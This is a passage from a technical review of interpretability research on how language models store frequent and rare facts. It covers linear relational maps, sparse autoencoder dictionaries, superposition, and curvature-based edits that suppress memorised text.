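The thresholds are averages over all of a relation's pairs, so they do not show how often any one fact must occur. If one of a relation's 20 pairs co-occurs 19,050 times and the others 50 times each, the average is 1,000, although 19 of the 20 facts are far below it. The average also does not show how much evidence the model has for the shared map. An average of 1,000 amounts to 200,000 co-occurrences for a relation with 200 different pairs, but 20,000 for one with 20. The biography and regression experiments suggest that this difference in variety could matter a great deal, but the study does not separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

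Some relations were also linear below the threshold. According to the paper's abstract, linear maps form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above it, but according to the conclusion, frequencies below it do not produce them. The abstract's wording fits the results better. For example, at one stage of training, the relation between foods and their countries had a causality of 65% when the model could answer only 42% of the questions. The shared map was partly in place before the model knew most of the facts, and accuracy caught up later.

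The relation between stars and their constellations had the opposite pattern. Its pairs co-occurred an average of only about 21 times in the whole dataset. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. This is the closest the study comes to supporting the other half of the hypothesis, that a model stores rare facts without a shared feature. But low causality shows only that one linear map does not describe the computation. The model might use a shared nonlinear method, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how it recalls these facts.

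Only one other relation, between companies and their products, had an accuracy far above its causality. In the fully trained model, the two scores differed by 11 percentage points on average. Relations with low causality therefore tended to have low accuracy too, which would be unlikely if the model usually memorised rare facts one by one. This agrees with the pretraining experiments, where models that failed to learn a rare rule usually learned little about its examples either.

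The study is also correlational. Because of the cost, Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model with different counts, so other differences between relations could explain part of the result. For example, several common relations are about countries, which writers may describe in more regular ways than stars. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the way text presents facts has little effect on whether a linear map forms, but the biography experiments, where wording and order mattered a great deal, make that doubtful. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation was only 0.42. Co-occurrence is a poorer measure there, because a writer can explain what a historian does without using the exact phrases in the dataset.

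### Predicting frequency from the map

Merullo and colleagues then tried to predict how often a term occurs in the training data from the scores of its linear map. They fitted a statistical model to some relations and tested it on others. For objects, such as "The Beatles" in the relation between singers and bands, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. Predictions were about 30 percentage points less accurate when the statistical model used only the language model's accuracy and the probability the language model assigned to the right answer.

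Part of this signal carried over between models. Predictors fitted to OLMo estimated the frequency of 65% of GPT-J's objects to within a factor of ten, compared with 42% from probabilities and accuracy and 31% from guessing the average frequency. The advantage was much smaller from GPT-J to OLMo, where the figures were 49%, 41% and 41%. The scores evidently contain information about frequency beyond what a model's confidence provides.

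The predictions were much less useful for individual facts. Predictions of how often a subject and object co-occur were little better than guessing the mean, even though a relation's average co-occurrence count is the best predictor of its causality. Estimates could also depend heavily on the subject used. "Princess Diana" occurs about 27,000 times in GPT-J's training data, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Frequency seems to predict whether a relation has a shared map better than it predicts how the model stores a single fact.

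### Dictionary entries for individual concepts

A linear relational embedding requires researchers to choose a relation in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for directions without such a list. It rewrites a model's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each dᵢ is a direction of length one, called an entry in the dictionary, and fᵢ is how strongly that entry is active. The dictionary has many more entries than the model has dimensions. Training minimises

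‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises activity, so for any token most entries end up at zero. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry is active and try to work out what it represents.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by their employer, Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

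Many entries were clearly shared features. One was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also on photographs of it, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another was active on code that adds numbers, including code that does so by calling another function. When the researchers forced this entry to be active on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the answer 3. An entry for a single object, such as the bridge, can still be abstract in the sense used here, because it is active across many different sentences about that object rather than storing one sentence or one fact.

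To find out which concepts have entries, Templeton and colleagues:

1. gave Sonnet a phrase that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman"
2. took the five entries that were most active on the last token
3. had Sonnet write an explanation of each entry from the texts on which it was active
4. asked a person to judge whether any explanation specifically identified the concept.

They tested chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. To estimate frequency, they searched for each name in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. This overcounts a few names, such as the element lead.

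Frequent concepts nearly always had an entry and rare ones seldom did. The last column of the table is one divided by the number of live entries, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having an entry was similar in all four categories and slightly below this value.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Live entries | One over live entries |
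|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | once per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | once per 12 million tokens |

If the trend continues, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to include a concept that appears once per billion tokens. It would need about 400 billion to include the small-town mayor, who is mentioned five times in perhaps 2 trillion tokens.

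### Why a missing entry does not mean a missing concept

In these dictionaries, frequent concepts get directions of their own and rare ones don't. There are several reasons why a dictionary may lack an entry for a concept that the model represents, so this is weaker support for the hypothesis than it first seems.

The main difficulty is separating a concept's frequency in Sonnet's training data from its frequency in the autoencoder's. An entry reduces the autoencoder's loss only when the concept appears in the autoencoder's own training data. Templeton and colleagues used a mixture of text very similar to the one Sonnet had trained on, so a concept that was rare for Sonnet was usually rare for the autoencoder too. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how much the result depends on each frequency.

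The size of the dictionary could produce the pattern even if Sonnet represented every concept equally well. Suppose concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the concept of rank r appears on a fraction C/r of tokens. A dictionary with N live entries does best, roughly, by covering the N most frequent concepts, the rarest of which has frequency C/N. Doubling N then halves the threshold, however the model represents the concepts. Templeton and colleagues suggest a link to Zipf's law but describe it as speculative. Such a link would explain why the threshold is inversely proportional to N, but not why the constant is close to one.

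Sonnet can also give facts about concepts that have no dictionary entry. It can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found that their largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. They suspect that their dictionaries are missing most of the layer's features, and that the full set may be orders of magnitude larger.

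A concept may also be present as a combination of other entries. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City without an entry for the city itself. A model may build a rare concept from shared features rather than memorise it separately, as the word experiments of Prieto and colleagues also suggested.

Even when a concept appears in the dictionary, the number of entries it gets depends on the dictionary's size. One "San Francisco" entry in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. We therefore can't determine how many directions a model uses for a topic by counting entries.

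### Dictionaries trained to find rare concepts

Researchers can separate the effect of the autoencoder's training data from that of the model's by keeping the model fixed and changing only the autoencoder's data. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this in *Decoding Dark Matter* with Google's language model Gemma-2b. They started with an existing 16,384-entry autoencoder trained on general web text. They then searched that web text for passages similar to about 9,000 tokens of physics papers, and continued training the autoencoder on the 14 million tokens they found. For comparison, they continued training another copy on the general text.

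To check which physics terms the entries covered, Muhamed and colleagues calculated the ten vocabulary tokens that each entry most strongly promotes as the model's next word. They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten for at least one entry. The specialised dictionary covered a much larger proportion of the tokens that were rare in physics papers, and many of these were physics terms. They found the same with toxic text.

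Both dictionaries were the same size and described the same model, so the model's training data cannot explain the difference. At least some concepts missing from a general dictionary must have recoverable directions in the activations. The test for coverage is fairly loose, because an entry can promote a token without representing the corresponding concept. But the researchers also replaced the model's activations on physics text with each autoencoder's reconstruction. For the same number of active entries, the model predicted the text better with the specialised reconstruction, so the specialised dictionary had captured more of what the model uses.

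Muhamed and colleagues also changed the autoencoder's loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over examples, so common concepts dominate. They used

(1/t) log(average of e^(tL))

where L is the loss on one example. When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch, so the autoencoder has to attend more to the examples it reconstructs worst. According to the paper, this improved the detection of rare concepts, at the cost of less precise control over individual ones. The concepts that a dictionary includes therefore depend on its training objective as well as its data and size.

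These experiments don't show that Gemma represents rare physics terms as clearly as common ones. A rare term's direction could be weaker or overlap more with other directions, and an autoencoder could still recover it after training on enough examples. The experiments also don't include concepts so rare that even a targeted search finds few passages, such as the small-town mayor.

### Entries that change from one run to the next

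If an autoencoder has found a real direction in the model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find it too. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one so as to maximise the average cosine similarity between partners, ignoring sign:

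consistency = (1/n) × maximum over pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

A value of 1 means that the two dictionaries contain the same directions. The value was about 0.80 for an autoencoder that was trained on Pythia-160M and keeps only a fixed number of entries active on each token. Entries that were active more often were more consistent.

| Active, per million tokens | Number of entries | Average similarity to the partner entry |
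|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Even 0.51 is far above chance. In the model's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions would score about 0.15. Scores in the rarest group also varied widely (standard deviation 0.28), so the group probably contains some entries that reappear almost exactly and others that don't reappear at all.

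Song and colleagues reproduced the trend in artificial data where rare features had directions just as definite as common ones, so the trend alone does not show that rare concepts lack clear directions. They created 800 features, each a random direction of the same kind, and divided them into ten groups whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. An autoencoder with 80 entries recovered features from the common groups better than those from the rare ones. The number of entries representing a group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group receives about 38 of the 80 entries and the least common, a tenth as frequent, receives one or two, so the autoencoder had little capacity left for the rare features.

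This study measures frequency by how often an entry is active, not by how often the concept occurred in Pythia's training data. The cause could also run the other way, because an entry that represents a concept poorly may fail to activate on many of its occurrences and so appear rare. When 160 entries were used for artificial data with 80 features, two runs agreed less with each other than each did with the true features, because several entries could stand for the same feature. Low consistency is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a direction for a concept.

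### Whether frequent concepts overlap as well

The other prediction of the hypothesis is that a model packs rare items into overlapping directions and keeps frequent ones apart. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* distinguishes two regimes, using a version of the toy model in which feature frequencies fall with rank. In weak superposition, a network with m dimensions represents roughly the m most frequent features without interference and drops the rest. In strong superposition, it represents nearly all the features, and their directions overlap. The researchers moved networks between the regimes by changing weight decay. A strong penalty on large weights produced weak superposition, while a penalty that pushed every feature's direction towards length one produced strong superposition.

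Neither regime matches the hypothesis exactly. Under weak superposition, the model keeps frequent features apart but drops rare ones instead of memorising them, and under strong superposition, frequent features overlap too.

To find out which regime real language models are in, the researchers treated each vocabulary token as a feature. They analysed the output matrices of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The output matrix has one row per token and multiplies the final activations to give each token its score. These models have vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more but at most a few thousand dimensions.

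No row in any of the models had zero length, so the researchers conclude that the models represent every token and are in strong superposition. They then scaled all the rows to length one and calculated the cosine between every pair. The average squared cosine was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, as it would be for random directions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is therefore about 0.016, the size of the noise that *Predictable Confabulations* assumes in its account of factual recall.

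How loss changes with network width, m, indirectly supports this conclusion. In weak superposition, the loss comes from dropped features and falls slowly as the network widens if feature frequencies follow Zipf's law. With 50,000 features, widening the network from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions would reduce the loss by about 35%. In strong superposition, the loss comes from interference and falls roughly as 1/m, so the same change would reduce it by about 75%. Across the four families, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), which is much closer to the prediction for strong superposition. But wider models are usually deeper too, and other theories also predict that loss falls as 1/m.

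Some overlap among 50,000 rows is unavoidable in 4,096 dimensions, but the amount can differ from token to token. The study averages over all pairs without separating frequent tokens from rare ones. Suppose a model gave each of its 1,000 most frequent tokens its own dimension and spread the other 49,000 at random through the remaining 3,096. The average squared overlap would be about 0.00031, compared with 0.00024 if all the tokens were spread at random through the whole space. The measured values are noisy and follow 1/m only roughly, so a difference of this size could easily go unnoticed, and the study doesn't rule out that the most common words have dimensions of their own.

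The length of a row in the output matrix is also weak evidence. Training normally starts from random weights, so a row can have a non-zero length even if the token was so rare that the model never learned to use it. Tokens are also only a stand-in for features, since a feature such as "mentions a dog" is not a token, and a row does not show how earlier layers represent the concept.

In the toy networks with strong superposition, the more frequent features tended to have longer directions, with small and fairly even overlaps between them. About m²/2 features had these longer directions, and the rest had shorter ones. According to the researchers, when a few features were far more common than the others, the frequent ones overlapped less and the rare ones more. Frequency then affects how much a feature overlaps with others, but it doesn't divide features into those in superposition and those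 outside it.

Even this difference may not appear among tokens. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions, so m²/2 is about 295,000, several times its vocabulary. If real models behave like the toy networks, they have room to give every token a fairly long direction with small overlaps. Differences due to frequency would be more likely in the middle layers, which may have to represent many millions of features, judging by the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

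Some overlap between directions also reflects shared properties rather than interference. The researchers note that "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", so training pulls the two tokens' directions closer together. Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sonnet, where the directions nearest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge included those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, while those for tourist sights in other regions were further away. A common word can overlap many others because it shares properties with them, so superposition among frequent concepts like these may partly result from abstraction.

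## Evidence from weights: separating item-specific from widely shared components

A direction in a model's activations does not show how many inputs depend on the weights that produce it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues investigated this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They split weight matrices into components and ranked the components by how much the model's predictions depend on them across a large sample of text. They then removed the lowest-ranked components and recorded which abilities the model lost.

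### Why a sharp but rare component looks flat

The ranking uses loss curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Near a minimum, moving them a small distance ε raises the loss by about

½cε²

where c is the curvature. With a step of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 if c is 2 and by 1 if c is 200.

Curvature measured on one passage can differ greatly from curvature averaged over many. Earlier studies found high curvature for individual memorised examples, because a small change to the relevant weights can break exact recall. But different memorised passages depend on different directions in weight space, so each direction matters to very few passages and has low average curvature. A direction that many passages use keeps a moderate average because their contributions add up.

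The table shows this with three invented components and a sample of 10,000 passages.

| Component | Passages that use it | Curvature on each of those passages | Average over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Adding two numbers | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| One memorised passage | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The memorised component is 500 times as sharp as the agreement component on the passage that uses it, but its average sharpness is 20 times lower.

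Average curvature therefore depends on how much text uses a component, whether that text is varied or repetitive. If the sample contained 100 copies of the memorised passage, that component's average would rise to 10, the highest of the three, although it would still serve only one passage. For the same reason, a component that stores a much-copied licence could look like a shared mechanism. The addition component serves every sum, including new ones, but ranks close to the memorised passage's component because few passages contain sums.

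### Estimating curvature with K-FAC

The Hessian, the full table of a model's curvatures, has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to calculate for a large model. Merullo and colleagues approximated it with K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), a method first developed for training networks efficiently. They applied it to the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token position separately.

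Let a be the list of activations that enter a weight matrix W at one position. Let g be the gradient at its output, which measures how much the loss would change with each number that comes out. K-FAC needs two averages over the sample:

A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

These are the covariances of the activations and the gradients, without subtracting the means. Each has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of each direction is the average squared strength of the activations or gradients along it. Pairing an output direction uᵢ from G with an input direction vⱼ from A gives one component of the weight matrix:

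W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The component's estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two eigenvalues. It is high when text often produces strong activations along vⱼ and the loss is often sensitive to changes along uᵢ.

K-FAC multiplies two separate averages, which can make the curvature of a rare component seem even lower than it is. Suppose the activations along vⱼ and the gradients along uᵢ both have a squared strength of 1 on the same 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. The exact average of their product is 0.01, but each eigenvalue is 0.01, so K-FAC gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

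The score also ignores Cᵢⱼ, the amount of the component that the matrix contains. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project to reproduce the work on a smaller model, proposes multiplying the score by Cᵢⱼ², but lists only expected results.

### Memorised and other text in the same model

Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature for OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens. They classed a passage as memorised if the model could continue it verbatim, usually for 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt. They then compared how strongly the input directions of different components were activated by memorised text and by other text.

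At layer 22, the bottom half of the components responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. The bands in between followed the same order. Singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks a matrix's directions by size without using any data, produced a less consistent order.

These differences are modest. Both kinds of text activate components throughout the ranking, so the model does not have a separate set of components for memorised text.

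Memorised text also tends to be unusual. The paper's examples include lists of HTML tags, tables of Spanish verbs and runs of numbers. The lowest-ranked directions are largely those that typical text activates least, so unusual text might activate them more strongly even if the model has not memorised it. Comparing memorised passages with equally unusual text from outside the training data would test this.

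### Images with random labels

An experiment with image classifiers largely avoids that problem. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training images in ImageNet, a large set of photographs, then trained vision transformers with 86 million parameters on the full set. The relabelled photographs were ordinary, but no general rule could predict their labels, so the models had to memorise them. In the last layer, the top tenth of components responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labelled images as to memorised ones.

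With low-curvature components removed from the first and last layers, the model gave the random label for 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of them, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had therefore kept the general features it needed to classify these images, but the memorised labels had overridden them.

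Removing small singular directions was equally effective at reducing recall of the random labels, but it recovered the true label for only 58.9% of the images and raised accuracy on new ones by less than a point. Training with more weight decay generally separated high- and low-curvature components more clearly, which fits the earlier evidence that weight decay favours shared storage.

### Removing low-curvature components from a language model

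Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B. They kept the highest-ranked components that together made up 60% of the total estimated curvature, and set the rest to zero. They chose the layers and the threshold by trying many settings on half of 1,000 memorised passages, and held out the other half for testing.

They compared this edit with an SVD version and with BalancedSubnet, which uses a set of memorised passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. The table includes perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

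| Version of the model | Test passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The researchers used the quotations only for testing, and BalancedSubnet's weaker effect on them makes sense if different memorised texts depend partly on different weights. The SVD edit did about as well as the curvature edit, so suppressing recitation does not require ranking weight components by curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest singular directions may line up with the high-curvature ones, but they did not test this directly.

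In the 1-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for SVD and 57.0% for BalancedSubnet. But it raised perplexity more than BalancedSubnet did.

A drop in recitation is weak evidence on its own, because nearly any damage to a model can introduce an error into a long passage. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), GPT-2-XL could still recite 330 sequences after random attention heads were removed, and 473 when the removed heads were chosen to preserve its performance. Random removal also raised perplexity from about 10 to 147. The curvature edit raised perplexity by only 20%, so it damaged recitation much more than ordinary prediction.

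The edit also did not remove every memory. When the researchers changed the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The edited model continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, and it recited more of the quotations than of the other passages. Very frequent texts may therefore depend on high-curvature components even though they are memorised, as in the example with 100 copies. But the quotation test requires only 8 correct tokens instead of 48, which could also explain why the model recited more of the quotations.

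### From recitation to reasoning

Other abilities suffered to different degrees. The edited model's accuracy was 66–74% of the unedited model's on the main mathematics tests and 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory. It was 93–99% on questions with the relevant text in the prompt and 95–106% on logical reasoning. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
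|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Deducing the order of three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% | 56.8% |
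| Deducing the order of seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% | 36.0% |

Accuracy on multi-step arithmetic, which is not among the main mathematics tests, fell to 40% of its original level. The gains in logic are small and may be partly due to chance. Scores on the logic tests change in steps of 0.4 points, which implies about 250 questions per test, so the largest gain is 12 more correct answers.

The activations matched this pattern of damage. In the edited layers, memorised text activated low-curvature components about 1.6 times as strongly as one set of open-book questions did, and the edit barely affected performance on those questions. Simple sums also activated these components more strongly than ordinary text did. The ranking of tasks by damage is therefore unlikely to reflect only how strictly each one was scored.

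### Why arithmetic suffers

The arithmetic results are a problem for the hypothesis, because the rules of addition are general, yet the model appears to add numbers using components that rank alongside those for memorised passages. The edit seems to affect calculation more than the reasoning around it. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but gave the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220. Its accuracy on a set of harder mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its accuracy on computer science questions from the same benchmark stayed at about 26%.

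The model may have memorised sums instead of learning a rule. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model with 7 billion parameters could easily store a table of their sums. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, the company where Merullo and colleagues did this work, compares the result to people's reliance on multiplication tables. It also mentions earlier research that found features for adding numbers in particular ranges. Such features would be narrower than a general rule but still shared by many sums.

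The model may instead do arithmetic with a general method that needs precise weights. For example, if it adds numbers using waves, as some networks do for modular addition, small errors could easily change the answer. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing whole layers near the middle of a model also caused large drops in accuracy on 200 simple arithmetic problems. Removing layers does not target low-curvature components, so arithmetic may be fragile in general.

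BalancedSubnet's results are evidence against this explanation, because it raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did but damaged arithmetic much less. However, it also kept the model's ranking of likely next tokens closer to the original (0.97 against 0.91, where 1 means no change), so it may have disturbed most of the model's computations less. A fairer comparison would remove random components until perplexity rose by the same amount.

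The components for arithmetic may also rank low because calculations make up a small share of the sample, though this seems unlikely at first. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper that introduced these models, mathematical text made up 20.8% of the 50-billion-token mixture for the 7B model's mid-training stage. Merullo and colleagues drew their sample of 20 million tokens from mixtures that include this kind of data. If the proportion were the same, about 4 million of those tokens would be mathematical.

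But most of the tokens in a worked problem are not the results of calculations. If one token in 20 is a result, results make up about 1% of the sample, which could be few enough that the components used to predict them score very low under K-FAC. Researchers could test this by adding many different sums to the sample and estimating the curvature again. The components of a general method should then rise much further in the ranking than components that each store one sum.

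*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) used a different method and found a similar split between calculation and reasoning. Strengthening weights specific to mathematics mainly corrected calculation errors and left the reasoning steps largely unchanged. Removing those weights reduced mathematical ability but had little effect on other tasks. Models may therefore calculate with weights that are more specialised than the ones they use to reason, but specialised weights can still be shared across many different sums.

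Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause, but suggest that low-curvature directions might contain precise and sophisticated structure instead of memorised items. If the result occurs because arithmetic needs precision or makes up a small share of the sample, arithmetic is still a shared feature. Low curvature would then identify components that the model uses for little of the text, whether they store one item or implement a rule.

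### Frequent and infrequent facts

The paper's most direct evidence on frequency comes from comparing 26 factual relations. After the edit, accuracy on frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. Accuracy on companies' chief executives, one of the least frequent relations, fell by 78% relative to its original level. This supports the weak form of the hypothesis, because recalling facts from less frequent relations seems to depend more on components that the model uses for little text.

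However, the ranking of relations comes from Merullo's earlier study and an older OLMo model with different training data. The ranking reflects how readily each relation forms a linear map, which is related to frequency but distinct from it. The relations that survived the edit may have survived because the model uses one map for all their facts.

The analysis also does not compare popular and obscure facts within the same relation. Relations differ in ways besides popularity, such as how often their facts change. For example, companies replace their chief executives more often than countries change their largest city. Relative drops can also exaggerate changes from a low starting point, since a fall from 9% to 2% is also a 78% drop.

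### Tests in smaller networks

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in networks small enough that they could calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, plus 500 images of random noise with random labels.

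Keeping only about 45 of the highest-curvature directions in the first layer left accuracy on photographs close to its maximum but reduced accuracy on the noise images to below 30%. In the last layer, keeping more directions raised accuracy on both kinds of image together, so curvature separated the two kinds in the first layer but not in the last.

Bernstein and colleagues also measured the share of examples that use each direction. If cᵢ is example i's contribution to the curvature of a direction, the share is

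(Σcᵢ)² / (n Σcᵢ²)

This share equals 1 if all n examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. In the first layer, it fell about tenfold from the highest-curvature directions to the lowest. Photographs contributed most to the highest-curvature directions, and noise images contributed most to the lowest. Low-curvature directions therefore depended on fewer examples, but a drop from all the examples to just one would have been about 50,000-fold. When the memorised examples were photographs with wrong labels, they made up the same proportion of the contributions at every level of curvature.

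In another of their experiments, removing the nine directions that mattered most to a single noise image reduced accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%. The network had evidently stored many of these images in overlapping directions, perhaps because the images resemble one another. Doing the same for a mislabelled photograph left accuracy on the mislabelled photographs at 99.8%.

The separation also depended on the data used to calculate curvature. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the high-curvature directions across the whole network mainly captured the true task if the calculation used only correctly labelled images. If it included mislabelled images, the separation was visible only in individual layers. Merullo and colleagues calculated curvature on a sample of OLMo's training data, which contains memorised text, so a cleaner sample might have given a clearer separation.

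Bernstein and colleagues then applied the method to a small transformer trained on in-context regression. Like some of the transformers Raventós and colleagues trained, it had lost part of its early ability on new tasks. Removing low-curvature directions from an MLP in the middle of the network closed about half the gap between its performance on new tasks and its earlier best. The transformer had therefore kept at least part of its general method while relying on the memorised tasks.

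They also analysed a linear model that shows how an edit of this kind can remove general knowledge along with memorised items. Each example has r useful features and d random ones, which act as a barcode that the model can use to memorise wrong labels. The barcode features have a variance of 1. With n training examples, the model's high-curvature directions separate a useful feature from the barcode only if its variance is above

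1 + √(d/(n − r))

With 1,000 barcode features and n − r equal to 4,000, the threshold is 1.5. Below it, removing low-curvature directions discards useful information as well as memorised noise. A feature active on few examples has low variance unless it is very strong when active, so a rare but general feature could be lost in the same way.

A related measure is the curvature of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights. According to *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), it can show when an image generator has begun to memorise, but not how often the generator copies a particular image.

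Models can also use low-curvature directions to learn new, general skills. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine edits to directions that matter little to a model's existing abilities, meaning those with low curvature on the data where performance should be preserved. *CurvDelta* (2026) confines further training in the same way and reports improvements in mathematical reasoning and code generation.
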